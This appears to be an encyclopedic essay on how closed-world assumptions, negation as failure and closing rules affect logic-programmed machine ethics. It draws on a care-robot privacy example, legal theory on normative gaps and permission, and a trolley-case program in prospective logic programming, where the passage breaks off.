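# Closed-world assumptions and negation as failure in logic-programmed machine ethics

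## Logic programs and what they conclude from silence

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computer systems that take moral considerations into account when they choose or recommend an action. Such a system might advise a nurse or decide whether a household robot should follow an order. Some researchers write the moral part of the system as a logic program, which is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives answers to queries. The advantages are mostly practical. A doctor untrained in programming can read a rule and object to it. Moral rules tend to have exceptions (keep a confidence, unless the patient agrees to share it), and logic programs can express them compactly. Since every positive answer comes from a chain of rules, the system can also print that chain as its explanation.

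The compact way of writing exceptions relies on a convention that when a program offers no way to derive a statement, the computer proceeds as if the statement were false. If the statement is "this action is forbidden", an action nobody thought about can get the same answer as one the authors examined and cleared. The definitions behind this convention come from 1970s and 1980s work on databases and programming languages, where a wrong "no" usually mattered less.

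### A small program

Suppose a care robot works in a patient's home and has to respect her privacy. Its moral code has four lines:

```
discloses(tell_daughter).
discloses(tell_employer).
consented(tell_daughter).
forbidden(X) ← discloses(X), not consented(X).
```

The first three lines are facts. Telling the patient's daughter about the diagnosis discloses private information, telling her employer does too, and the patient consented to telling the daughter. The fourth line is a rule, in which the arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for any action. A single statement without variables, such as `forbidden(tell_employer)`, is a ground atom. A query tests whether such an atom follows from the program.

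The robot can also perform `hide_pill`, which means slipping a tablet into the patient's food without telling her. The code contains no facts about this action, and its only rule is about disclosure. Much depends on the result of the query `forbidden(hide_pill)`.

### The closed-world assumption

Readers of a flight timetable assume that flights it doesn't list don't exist. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977), a workshop paper published in a book the following year, starts from this habit. In its example, someone who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities. The closed-world assumption generalises this habit by holding that every true statement of a given kind can be derived from the database, so any such statement that cannot be derived is false. Under the open-world assumption, a statement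 that cannot be derived may still be true.

In symbols, for a database DB the closed-world answers are the consequences of

DB ∪ {¬A : A is a ground atom that DB does not entail}

where ¬ is the ordinary "not" of logic. Reiter's illustration has four teachers, three students and a table of four teaching pairs. Who does not teach student B? Under the open-world assumption nobody qualifies, because the table holds no negative facts. Under the closed-world assumption the answer is the two teachers whom the table does not pair with B. To get that answer with an open world, someone would have to store the eight negative pairs as well, and in a database of realistic size the negative facts swamp the positive ones.

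Reiter wrote that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". The convention cannot be used if the keeper of the table does not know whether a given teacher has a given student. Reiter thought most applications met this condition. An airline's timetable does, more or less by construction, since the airline also decides which flights to run. A list of prohibitions meets it in the same way only if an action is wrong because it is listed. Imielinski (1999), in a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, credited the paper with showing that both policies are equally reasonable ways to interpret a database, which leaves the choice to whoever knows what the data cover.

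Even with complete knowledge, the closed-world assumption can make a program inconsistent. A database that contains only "A or B" entails neither A nor B, so the assumption adds ¬A and ¬B, which together contradict "A or B". An ethics board would produce such a database if it ruled that "at least one of these two treatments is wrong" without settling which.

The privacy code has the same problem if its arrow and "not" are read as the connectives of ordinary logic. Telling the employer discloses private information, so the rule then amounts to "the patient consented to telling the employer, or telling the employer is forbidden". Neither half follows from the code by itself, so the closed-world assumption denies both, and the code becomes inconsistent. Reiter proved that this inconsistency cannot arise in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are disjunctions with at most one un-negated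 atom. But a rule with an exception, read this way, has at least two un-negated atoms, since its conclusion and its exception both count. The simple closed-world assumption therefore fails on the sort of rule that attracted ethicists to logic programming.

### Negation as failure and the completed program

The solution is to follow the direction of the rule by looking for consent first and only then drawing the conclusion about prohibition. Prolog, the logic programming language developed in Marseille, had worked this way since 1975, as Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017) recount in *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming*. Its inference rule, negation as failure, lets "not p" succeed when the attempt to derive p fails.

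To answer the query `forbidden(tell_employer)`, the computer takes the only rule that could prove it and tries to prove the rule's two conditions. The first, `discloses(tell_employer)`, is a fact. To test the second, "not consented", the computer separately tries to derive `consented(tell_employer)`. The only fact about consent concerns the daughter, so the attempt fails, "not consented" succeeds, and the answer is yes. For the daughter, the computer can derive consent, so the second condition fails and the rule does not apply. For `hide_pill`, the computer finds no fact about disclosure, so the query fails without a check for consent, and "not forbidden(hide_pill)" succeeds.

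This was useful, but on the accepted reading of the time it was also a fallacy. A set of "if" statements says when things are true and never entails that anything is false. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, supplied a justification. His inference rule allows "not P" when every possible proof of P fails, and he showed that the conclusions it reaches follow by ordinary logic from a stronger theory, the completed database, which he took the written clauses to give implicitly. To complete a predicate, one gathers all its rules and turns "if" into "if and only if":

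```
forbidden(X) ↔ discloses(X) ∧ ¬consented(X)
discloses(X) ↔ X = tell_daughter ∨ X = tell_employer
consented(X) ↔ X = tell_daughter
```

Clark also needed equality axioms, so that different names stand for different things. With these axioms, hiding a pill is neither of the two disclosures, so ¬forbidden(hide_pill) follows as a theorem.

The rule made unconsented disclosure sufficient for wrongness, and the first line of the completion makes it necessary as well. On this reading, someone who writes one rule about confidentiality has also asserted that nothing else is wrong. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* states the general commitment that the clauses for an atom cover all the cases in which it is true. *Computational Intelligence* (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 1998) describes the limiting case, in which a predicate has no clauses and is therefore completed as false.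 If the robot's designers add a rule against deception but no facts about which actions deceive, the completed code entails that no action deceives anyone.

Completion also explains an odd property of these programs. In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Here it can. Add the fact `consented(tell_employer)` and the earlier conclusion, that telling the employer is forbidden, disappears. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, and it is what makes exceptions cheap, since nobody has to rewrite the rule when a consent form arrives. Negative conclusions are exposed in the same way. Suppose someone later adds two lines:

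```
deceives(hide_pill).
forbidden(X) ← deceives(X).
```

The completion of "forbidden" now includes a second way for an act to be forbidden, which reverses the theorem that hiding the pill is not forbidden. Nothing about pills or patients has changed. The original theorem held only because nobody had yet written the second rule.

### Stable models

Completion gives weak results when rules run in a circle. Imagine a principle that like cases deserve like treatment, written for two similar actions a and b:

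```
forbidden(a) ← forbidden(b).
forbidden(b) ← forbidden(a).
```

Prolog follows this loop forever. The completion reduces to forbidden(a) ↔ forbidden(b), which is true if both actions are forbidden or if neither is. In 1988, Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed a definition that resolves this ambiguity, and it has become the basis of answer set programming, a widely used style of logic programming.

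The definition tests a guess. Lierler (2024) sets it out in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*. Start with a set X of atoms, proposed as the complete list of what is true, and simplify the program in the light of X:

1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not C" where C is in X.
2. In the rules that remain, strike out all the "not" conditions.

The result, called the reduct, contains no negation, so it has a single smallest set of atoms that satisfies it. If that set is X, then X is a stable model, also called an answer set.

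For the privacy code, guess

X = {discloses(tell_daughter), discloses(tell_employer), consented(tell_daughter), forbidden(tell_employer)}

The rule has one instance for each of the three actions. The daughter's instance contains "not consented(tell_daughter)", and that consent is in X, so the instance goes. The other two lose their "not" conditions. With the three facts, the reduct is

```
discloses(tell_daughter).
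discloses(tell_employer).
consented(tell_daughter).
forbidden(tell_employer) ← discloses(tell_employer).
forbidden(hide_pill) ← discloses(hide_pill).
```

Working upward from the facts, we get `forbidden(tell_employer)` from the fourth line and nothing from the fifth. The smallest satisfying set is X, so X is stable.

The test rejects any guess containing an atom that the reduct cannot derive. Adding `forbidden(hide_pill)` to X leaves the reduct unchanged, but the reduct's smallest set does not contain the new atom, so the guess fails. Another guess replaces `forbidden(tell_employer)` with `consented(tell_employer)`. This satisfies every rule in the ordinary logical sense, since a consented disclosure triggers no prohibition. But the reduct then loses the employer's rule, and no remaining rule derives `consented(tell_employer)`, so this guess fails too. The definition avoids the contradiction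 that arises from "consented or forbidden" under the plain closed-world assumption, because only "forbidden" has a rule that can derive it. In the circular program about like cases, the empty set is the only stable model, so neither action is forbidden.

A program may also have several stable models or none. The rules "alert the doctor if not the nurse" and "alert the nurse if not the doctor" together have two, one in which the doctor is alerted and one in which the nurse is. The single rule `forbidden(a) ← not forbidden(a)` has none, because assuming `forbidden(a)` leaves it without support, while leaving it out makes the rule derive it. Gelfond and Lifschitz at first expected a "well-behaved" program to have exactly one stable model. Lierler describes how, from 1999 on, programmers deliberately wrote programs with many stable models and treated each one as a solution to a search problem.

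Kahle (2021), in *Default Negation as Explicit Negation plus Update*, offers a reading that is easier to picture. Every atom starts out false, and the program is a series of corrections to that starting point. Kahle proves that the result coincides with the stable models. On this reading, the robot's code starts with no action forbidden and makes one correction, for the employer. The verdict on the hidden pill stays as it was at the start. Kahle describes the starting point as scepticism, which is apt for most predicates, but being sceptical that an action is forbidden means being lenient towards it.

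### Explicit negation

So far the program can reach a negative answer only by failing to derive the positive one. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, called this an important limitation because it leaves no direct way to represent incomplete information. They added a second, explicit negation, written here as a minus sign, where -p holds only if the program derives that p is false. The answer to a query p is now yes if the answer set contains p, no if it contains -p, and unknown if it contains neither.

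The designers of the robot might add a rule that clears disclosures with consent:

```
-forbidden(X) ← discloses(X), consented(X).
```

The answer set gains one element, `-forbidden(tell_daughter)`. It gains nothing about the pill. If the designers want the old behaviour back, they can have it with one more line, which Gelfond and Lifschitz identified as the closed-world assumption for a single predicate:

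```
-forbidden(X) ← not forbidden(X).
```

| Query | Original code | With the consent rule | With the closed-world line as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbidden(tell_employer) | yes | yes | yes |
| forbidden(tell_daughter) | no | no | no |
| forbidden(hide_pill) | no | unknown | no |

The original code gives the daughter and the pill the same answer for different reasons, and the middle column distinguishes the two cases. The last line of code is a substantive claim, and with explicit negation, designers who believe it have to write it down. They can also include such a line for some predicates and omit it for others. A clinic that files every consent form might reasonably close "consented" and keep "forbidden" open.

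### Two readings of "not p"

Even when a program has explicit negation, the original "not p" can still mean either "p is false" or "this program gives no grounds for p". The difference is easy to miss because the computation is the same for both.

The second reading has its own formal theory. Autoepistemic logic, which Robert Moore developed in the 1980s, describes an agent that reasons about its own beliefs. It adds an operator B, for "I believe that", to ordinary logic, and the privacy rule becomes

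discloses(X) ∧ ¬B consented(X) → forbidden(X)

Suppose an agent knows only the facts and rules of the code. Nothing it knows implies that the patient consented to telling the employer, so it does not believe that she did. It can notice that it lacks this belief, and it concludes that telling the employer is forbidden. The agent believes neither that hiding the pill is forbidden nor that it is not forbidden. "Not forbidden(hide_pill)" is therefore true only in the sense that the agent does not believe hiding the pill is forbidden.

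Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens compare the two readings. On what they call the definitional view, which they trace to Clark, a program defines its predicates as a mathematics text does, and "not" is plain objective negation. On the autoepistemic view, a program states everything some agent knows, and "not" means "the agent does not know that". They test both views on the program `P ← not Q`, whose only stable model is {P}. In their first example, Q means that a man's family is safe after an earthquake, P means that he is unhappy, and he has had no news. The autoepistemic reading is correct here, since not knowing that they are safe makes him unhappy. Under the definitional reading, his lack of news would mean that they are not safe. In the second example, Q means that Lincoln is alive and P means that he is dead. Here the definitional reading is correct, and the autoepistemic one is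 wrong because it allows a situation in which Lincoln is both alive and dead. Denecker and colleagues conclude that two programmers can run the same program, get the same output, and disagree completely about what it means.

Only the first reading needs complete knowledge. If a theory entails either p or ¬p for every question of some kind, then a thorough search that fails to find p establishes ¬p. Without that guarantee, the failure doesn't show that p is false. The second reading needs only a thorough search, which is a fact about the program and the computer. If hiding pills is a serious wrong, "This code gives no ground for forbidding hidden pills" is still true, but "Hiding pills is not forbidden" is false if "forbidden" means forbidden by morality rather than by these four lines.

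Specialists disagree about what "not" meant in the 1988 definition of stable models. Denecker and colleagues take Gelfond and Lifschitz to have meant "not known", and the original paper does describe stable models as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold". Lierler reads "not" in these basic programs as "it is not the case that". A 1991 remark by Gelfond and Lifschitz supports her. They say that when an atom is missing from a stable model of a program without explicit negation, the atom is false, whereas in a program with explicit negation the absence of both p and -p means that nothing is known about p. *The informal semantics of Answer Set Programming* (2019) also favours Lierler's objective reading, because it better fits programs that generate candidate solutions and discard the bad ones. The mathematics doesn't settle which reading is right. But if the 1991 remark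 is the guide, whatever an ethics program cannot derive is false when the program uses negation as failure alone, and a designer who means only "not known" needs to make that explicit in the program.

Some programs make sense only on the second reading, such as one about scholarships that Gelfond and Lifschitz gave and Denecker and colleagues analyse. A school's rules make students with a high grade average eligible, along with minority students whose average is fair, and make students whose average is neither high nor fair ineligible. A further rule calls a student to interview if the program derives neither that she is eligible nor that she is ineligible. Brit belongs to a minority, but the school has no grades for her. David has a fair average and does not belong to a minority, a combination the rules don't cover. The program sends both to interview, although Brit's grades would be enough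 to settle her case, while David's case would need another rule.

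## From "not shown to be forbidden" to "permitted"

The robot's original code answers "no" to the query `forbidden(hide_pill)`. That does not yet tell the robot it may hide the pill, because the code has no rule about what is permitted. Its designers could supply one:

```
action(hide_pill).
permitted(A) ← action(A), not forbidden(A).
```

On their own, these two lines yield `permitted(hide_pill)`, because the computer can't derive the prohibition. Now swap the two moral predicates:

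```
action(hide_pill).
forbidden(A) ← action(A), not permitted(A).
```

This time the computer can't derive a permission, so it concludes `forbidden(hide_pill)`. Each program has one stable model, and the only fact about hiding pills in either program is that it is an action. Negation as failure works the same way in both. The verdicts differ because one programmer wrote "forbidden" after the "not" and the other wrote "permitted". A closing rule is a rule like this, which gives a moral status to every action the rest of the code leaves open. The first program has a permissive closing rule and the second a prohibitive one.

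A program with both rules has two stable models, one for each verdict, like the earlier pair of rules about alerting the doctor or the nurse. Prolog loops between the rules and never returns an answer.

A code written for one closing rule also tends to misbehave under the other. The privacy rule forbids disclosures without consent, so the patient's consent switches the prohibition off. With a permissive closing rule that is all the designers need. With a prohibitive one, telling the daughter comes out as forbidden even though the patient agreed to it, because nothing in the code grants a permission. The designers would have to add

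```
permitted(X) ← discloses(X), consented(X).
```

| Action | Privacy code, permissive closing rule | Privacy code, prohibitive closing rule | Prohibitive closing rule and the added permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell_employer | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| tell_daughter | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| hide_pill | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |

Only the employer's row stays the same throughout, since that is the only action for which somebody wrote a prohibition that applies.

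### Missing facts, missing norms and missing predicates

Whether a closing rule is reasonable depends on what the code lacks. In the scholarship program, Brit's case lacked a fact and David's lacked a rule. The care robot can face both problems. Suppose the patient's sister phones to ask about the diagnosis, but the robot has no record of consent, perhaps because nobody has entered a form the patient signed this morning. The form would settle the question, as Brit's grades would in her case.

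The pill is more like David's case if the designers have recorded `deceives(hide_pill)` but have written no rule about deception. Somebody then has to decide whether deceiving a patient for her own good is forbidden, and write that down, because more investigation won't help.

A third problem is that the code has no predicate at all for some features. Suppose the patient was heavily sedated when she consented to her daughter being told. Without a predicate for sedation, nobody can enter that fact and no rule can depend on it. The robot finds a record of consent and tells the daughter. This problem is harder to notice than the other two because the search for consent succeeds and the answer comes with a tidy explanation.

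The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin developed a theory in *Normative Systems* (1971) that separates these problems. An analyst chooses which features will count and lists every combination of their presence and absence. With n independent features this gives 2ⁿ cases, which Alchourrón and Bulygin call a universe of cases. The analyst then chooses the possible solutions, such as "forbidden" and "permitted", and checks which solution the code attaches to each case. In a 1999 lecture, Jorge Luis Rodríguez simplified their definition of a normative gap to a case that the code correlates with no solution from the chosen set.

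The privacy code has two features, disclosure and consent. With the extra rule that explicitly clears disclosures made with consent, and without any closing rule, it gives this result:

| Does the act disclose private information? | Did the patient consent to it? | Solution in the code |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | forbidden |
| yes | yes | permitted |
| no | no | none |
| no | yes | none |

Hiding the pill belongs in the third row. A haircut the patient asked for belongs in the fourth, so it is also a gap, though nobody would worry about it.

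A robot with complete knowledge of the facts knows which row it is in, but that knowledge doesn't fill in the last column. So the fact that the clinic files every form is a reason to close "consented", but not to close "forbidden". When the robot doesn't know whether the sister has consent, it doesn't know which of the first two rows applies. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this a gap of knowledge, and it can occur even in a code with no normative gaps.

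A missing predicate corresponds to a missing column. Adding sedation would split each row in two, and the designers might want different solutions for the two new rows. Alchourrón and Bulygin speak of an axiological gap when a code supplies a solution but leaves out a feature that, by some standard of value, should have made a difference. A code is therefore complete only relative to a list of features, and completeness is easy to achieve when the list is very short. If disclosure were the only feature, two rules would settle every case.

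### Weak and strong permission

The permissive closing rule blurs a distinction that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew in *Norm and Action* (1963). He calls an act weakly permitted if it is not forbidden, and strongly permitted if it is also subject to a norm, which roughly means that the authority behind the code considered the act and decided to allow it. Telling the daughter is strongly permitted once the code has a rule that allows disclosures made with consent. Hiding the pill is only weakly permitted, because no rule mentions it.

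Ratti and Rodríguez (2015), in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems*, trace the confusion to the word "not". "Act p is not forbidden in system S" can mean that S contains no norm prohibiting p. It can also mean that S contains a norm to the effect that p is not prohibited, in other words a norm permitting it. In symbols, with F for "forbidden" and P for "permitted":

- weak permission: Fp ∉ S
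- strong permission: Pp ∈ S

These correspond closely to the two negations of logic programming. `not forbidden(p)` checks that the program does not derive the prohibition, and `-forbidden(p)` is the permission itself.

Strong and weak permission coincide when S is both consistent and complete. If S is consistent, it never both permits and forbids an act, so every strongly permitted act is also weakly permitted. If S is complete, it permits or forbids every act, so every weakly permitted act is also strongly permitted. Ratti and Rodríguez prove that the two permissions coincide only when S meets both conditions, so anyone who treats them as interchangeable has assumed both. They prefer the names "negative" and "positive" permission because "strong" suggests that strong permission always implies weak permission, which is false in a code that contradicts itself.

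Explicit and weak permissions behave differently when designers revise a program. Suppose they have explicitly permitted hiding the pill with the line `-forbidden(hide_pill)`, and a colleague later adds the rule against deception. The program now derives both `forbidden(hide_pill)` and `-forbidden(hide_pill)`, so it has no consistent answer set, and the designers find out that they disagree. If hiding the pill was only weakly permitted, the new rule removes the permission without causing a conflict, so the designers get no warning.

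A closing rule such as `-forbidden(X) ← not forbidden(X)` confusingly mixes strong and weak permission. Its output looks exactly like a strong permission, so an auditor can't tell from the list of conclusions whether anyone considered the act, and has to check the derivation. But like a weak permission, the conclusion no longer follows once a new prohibition covers the act.

### Whether logic can close a code

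Lawyers have long argued over the maxim "whatever is not prohibited is permitted". Some have taken it to prove that a legal system can't have gaps. Alchourrón and Bulygin objected that the maxim has two readings and that neither rules out gaps.

In the weak sense, "permitted" just means "not prohibited", so the maxim that whatever is not prohibited is permitted is true of every code, even an empty one, and fills no gaps. In the strong sense, the maxim means that the code contains a permission for every act it doesn't prohibit. That would rule out gaps, but it is true only of codes that already have none. Someone can make it true by adding a norm that permits everything else. That norm is then part of the code's content, as substantive as the rule about privacy, and a different author could have added the opposite norm.

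The maxim seems more powerful than this because norms get confused with statements about norms. The negation of a norm prohibiting an act is a norm permitting it, so in a logic of norms "permitted" and "not prohibited" are equivalent. But a code that contains no norm prohibiting p may or may not contain one permitting p. Von Wright came to a similar view. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, quotes his 1999 answer to the question whether one can secure a legal order against gaps: "Certainly not by means of logic."

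The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen thought that people who claim there is a gap in the law are really complaining about the law. *The gaps in legal systems* quotes him as holding that a so-called gap is a case where applying existing law would be so absurd or unjust that the judge assumes it is not to be applied. This describes the case of the sedated patient well, where the code gives a bad answer. It fits the case of the hidden pill only if the code already permits whatever it doesn't mention, which is the point in dispute.

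Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, had a more careful argument, which Navarro reconstructs. Raz accepted that the law is sometimes indeterminate, because its concepts are vague or because the reasons it supplies conflict. He denied that it can have a gap merely because it contains nothing on a subject. His basic notion is a conclusive legal reason, meaning one that settles what the law requires. Write LRp for "the law gives a conclusive reason to do p", and L~Rp for "it is the law that there is no such reason". A gap about p would be a case in which neither holds:

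~(LRp ∨ L~Rp)

But Raz also accepted the equivalence

~LRp ↔ L~Rp

so that wherever the law gives no conclusive reason, it is the law that there is none. Substituting one side for the other turns the gap into ~(LRp ∨ ~LRp), which is a contradiction. Raz called the closure rules behind this step "analytic truths rather than positive legal rules", and concluded that they prevent gaps from occurring.

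The equivalence has a counterpart in logic programming. Let p be the act of refraining from hiding the pill, so that a conclusive reason for p is a prohibition on hiding it. Then ~LRp corresponds to `not forbidden(hide_pill)` and L~Rp to `-forbidden(hide_pill)`, and Gelfond and Lifschitz's optional closed-world line licenses the step from the first to the second. Since a program can consistently omit that line, the step isn't a logical truth about programs. Raz would have to show that something about law makes the equivalence true there, and Bulygin (2002) argues that Raz assumes this instead of showing it. Bulygin holds that whether a legal system is complete is an empirical question, settled by looking at its norms.

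The two sides would handle a complaint differently. The daughter discovers that the robot has been putting tablets in her mother's yoghurt and asks the manager of the care home to stop it. The code contains only the privacy rule. Raz discusses a dispute with the same structure, in which one party claims a right to a service, no law grants the right, and the court should therefore find for the other party. By the same reasoning, the code settles the matter, and the manager should dismiss the daughter's complaint because no rule supports it. Bulygin would say that the code leaves the matter open, so the manager has discretion and has to answer for the decision.

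Navarro objects to Raz that a tautology about what isn't prohibited can't decide a case and protects no one. Both objections apply here. Neither hiding the pill nor fishing it out of the yoghurt is regulated, so calling both "permitted" doesn't help the manager decide whom to support. A duty to dismiss unsupported complaints doesn't follow from the meaning of "permitted" either. It would need a source, such as a sentence in the home's procedures. A second home with the same privacy rule might have a procedure that lets robots do only what the code expressly allows, and its manager would uphold the complaint.

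This seems to me to favour Bulygin and Navarro's view as an account of written codes, because the two managers reach opposite results from the same privacy rule and nothing in the rule shows that either is mistaken.

Raz's view is more plausible as a claim about reasons. If there really is no reason of any kind against hiding the pill, hiding it wrongs nobody, and a further norm permitting it would be redundant. But a search through a program finds only the reasons its programmers wrote down.

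Raz also merges two situations that a designer would want to separate. When the law gives no conclusive reason for or against an act, he takes the reasons to be evenly balanced, so that both the act and its omission are permitted. Navarro replies that Raz gives no argument or example to show that such a case can't be unregulated. If an ethics board has weighed the patient's health against honesty and found them equal, "permitted" describes hiding the pills well, but it is a poor description if the board has never discussed the question.

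### Codes that an authority closes

Some codes have an author with the power to close them, and criminal law is the standard example. A court may not punish an act that no statute made criminal, under the principle that there is no crime without a law. Von Wright called a normative order containing such a principle "closed". Completeness is harder to achieve outside such areas. Ogleznev points out that real legal systems keep changing and that their norms come from several levels of authority, which leaves gaps and conflicts where weak and strong permission differ.

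A group at Imperial College London met the issue early, when it translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) report in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that negation as failure was adequate in most places where they needed negation, and that it suited exceptions particularly well. For example, section 11 makes certain people British citizens when the Act comes into force unless a later subsection excludes them. If the program can't show that someone is excluded, it treats them as included.

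They were careful about when this is legitimate. If there were a way to acquire citizenship outside the Act, failing to derive citizenship from the Act would not show that a person lacked it. They also remark that determining every legal provision that might bear on a case is notoriously difficult. They handled facts about individuals separately, with the system prompting the user for dates and places of birth as needed. They could therefore assume that the Act listed every route to citizenship without assuming that the computer already held every fact about a person.

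A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The group's first rule for this provision granted citizenship if the program could not show that the baby "was not born to a parent who qualifies". If the group had also used negation as failure for the inner "not", the program would have found no qualifying parent for a baby whose parents were both unknown. It would then have inferred that the baby was not born to one, treated the contrary as shown, and refused citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended.

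The group fixed this by writing "was not born to a parent who qualifies" as a separate positive predicate, which the program can derive only after identifying both parents and establishing that neither qualifies. If a parent is unknown, the program now decides in the baby's favour. The program is missing a fact rather than a norm, because the statute itself prescribes what to conclude when the parent is unknown. If someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies, the program withdraws its conclusion, but Sergot and colleagues found no provision in the Act for a child who loses citizenship in this way.

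Robert Kowalski, a member of the group, returned to the subject in 1989 in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. He argued that the problem with negation as failure is that it supplies the "only if" halves of all definitions "whether or not they are intended". Parliament does sometimes intend them. Section 37(4) closes the list of statuses by providing that after the Act comes into force nobody shall have the status of a Commonwealth citizen or British subject "otherwise than under this Act". Kowalski proposed that programmers do the same by declaring which predicates they have given all the clauses for, and that the computer use negation as failure only for those predicates. This would let the care robot infer "not consented" from a failure to prove consent, but it couldn't infer "not forbidden" in the same way until somebody declared the clauses for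 "forbidden" complete.

Kowalski also noticed that prohibitions don't work well as ordinary program rules. Under section 40(5), the Secretary of State shall not deprive a person of citizenship unless satisfied that keeping it is not conducive to the public good. If A stands for the deprivation and C for the Secretary of State being satisfied, the rule "C if A" would let the computer infer C from any deprivation, so it would constrain nobody. Kowalski instead reads the section as an integrity constraint, not(A and not C), which is violated when a deprivation occurs without the required judgment. He then shows how to remove the constraint by adding C as a condition to every rule that concludes A.

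Suppose an ethics program treats prohibitions as constraints. If it generates the available options and discards those that violate a constraint, all the others remain. The program therefore has a permissive closing rule in effect, even though the rule is not written in its code. The trolley programs in the next section work this way.

Computer security offers a simpler comparison, because designers there choose the closing rule openly. An access-control system decides which users or programs may use which resources. An allow-by-default policy grants every request that no entry blocks, as when a company's firewall stops traffic from a list of known malicious addresses and lets the rest through. A deny-by-default policy refuses every request that no entry allows. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended deny-by-default in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. If an administrator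 forgets an entry under that policy, a legitimate user is locked out and complains, whereas a forgotten entry under allow-by-default lets in an intruder who may go unnoticed.

That argument partly applies to the care robot. A forgotten prohibition on hiding pills could do harm for months, while a forgotten permission would inconvenience a nurse on the first day. But refusing a request on a computer usually leaves things as they were. A robot that does not hide the pill may leave the patient without her medicine, so refraining needs a moral assessment too. If the designers list "leave the pill untouched" as an action and grant no permissions, the prohibitive closing rule forbids both hiding the pill and leaving it untouched. The permissive rule can't produce this dilemma, since an act and its omission can both be permitted without contradiction. The prohibitive rule is safe only if the designers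 expressly permit at least one action in every situation.

The law also applies different closing rules to different actors. The English judge Sir John Laws held that a citizen may do everything that is not forbidden, whereas a public body may do only what the law allows. One reason for the citizen's rule is that people have an interest in running their own lives without asking permission. A care robot does not seem to have a comparable interest, as it acts on someone else's behalf and on a person who may be unable to object. In that respect it is more like a public body.

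### Whether anyone can close a moral code

Section 37(4) is true because Parliament enacted it, and the network owner's list of allowed users is complete because the owner decides who is allowed. But a programmer who adds a closing rule to a predicate that means "morally forbidden" is claiming that the code already lists everything that is morally wrong. That claim can be mistaken, because adding the rule does not make it true.

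Institutions can avoid this difficulty by making a narrower claim. A hospital's ethics board has the authority to declare its code of conduct exhaustive, so that staff face no discipline for anything the code omits. The predicate is then `forbidden_by_hospital_code`, and closing it is unobjectionable. A robot governed by this predicate can truthfully report that hiding the pill breaks no hospital rule. But the daughter may have been asking whether it was wrong to deceive her mother, and that question requires a different predicate, which the board has no authority to close. Whether anything could close it depends partly on what moral statements mean. Someone who thinks wrongness consists in violating a particular authority's commands will find closure more plausible than someone who doesn't.

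A moral theory can also be complete by construction. On a simple version of utilitarianism, an act is wrong exactly when some available alternative would produce more welfare:

```
forbidden(A) ← alternative(B, A), better(B, A).
```

A utilitarian can defend the closing rule here without appealing to any authority, because the theory itself includes both the "if" and the "only if", and so gives every act a status. But this defence depends on accepting the theory. A critic who believes that deception is wrong even when it does no harm will reject the closing rule while accepting every prohibition the theory yields. The robot also needs more factual knowledge to work out an act's status. If nobody has recorded that talking to the patient would turn out better than hiding her pill, the search for a better alternative fails, and hiding the pill comes out as permitted.

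Codes assembled from separate duties lack even this defence. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, whose 1930 list of basic duties has influenced machine ethics, explicitly did not claim that his list was complete. A programmer who encodes such a list and adds a rule permitting anything not shown to be forbidden is claiming that it is complete.

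## Trolley cases in prospective logic programming

The trolley problem is a set of imaginary cases that began with a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A trolley's conductor has fainted, and the trolley is heading for five people who can't get off the track in time. Someone nearby can save them, but only by doing something that kills one other person. Whether people approve depends heavily on how that person dies, so the cases are a demanding test for a program meant to reproduce moral judgments.

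In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (short version 2007, longer version 2009), Pereira and Saptawijaya encoded six of these cases as logic programs. The computer derives the consequences of each available action and discards any action that involves an intentional killing. Pereira and Saptawijaya say that the remaining scenarios contain "only permissible actions", which applies the unwritten permissive closing rule.

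### How the computer reaches a choice

The programs run on ACORDA, a system for prospective logic programming. A prospective program looks ahead by assuming each possible action in turn, deriving its consequences, and comparing the results. ACORDA dates from 2006, and its developers did not have a general implementation of morality in mind, as Pereira and Saptawijaya acknowledge in *Logic programming systems affording morality experiments* (2016).

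An abducible is a hypothesis that a program may assume without proof, and here each abducible stands for an action. This rule makes an action available (ACORDA writes the arrow as `<-`):

```
consider(A) <- expect(A), not expect_not(A).
```

An action is an option if the program gives a reason to expect it and no reason against it. Pereira and Saptawijaya explain that "not" before an atom means the atom is "false by default (close world assumption)". So if the computer can't derive an atom, they treat it as false rather than unknown.

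In the Bystander case, Hank is standing next to a switch that would turn the trolley onto a side track, where a man has his back turned. Here is the 2009 program, with explanatory comments added after the % signs:

```
side_track.
on_side(john).
human(john).

expect(watching).                                % Hank can watch
train_straight <- consider(watching).            % the trolley then keeps going
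end(die(5)) <- train_straight.                   % ending: the five die
observed_end <- end(X).                          % record that there is an ending

expect(throwing_switch) <- side_track.           % Hank can divert the trolley
turn_side <- consider(throwing_switch).          % the trolley then leaves the main track
kill(1) <- human(X), on_side(X), turn_side.      % one death if a person is there
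end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N).  % ending: the five survive, N others die
observed_end <- end(X,Y).                        % record that there is an ending

exclusive(throwing_switch,decide).
exclusive(watching,decide).
```

In `ni_kill`, "ni" stands for "not intentional". The last two lines stop Hank from doing both things at once.

Three more lines contain the prohibition:

```
falsum <- not observed_end.
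falsum <- intentional_killing.
intentional_killing <- end(save_men,i_kill(Y)).
```

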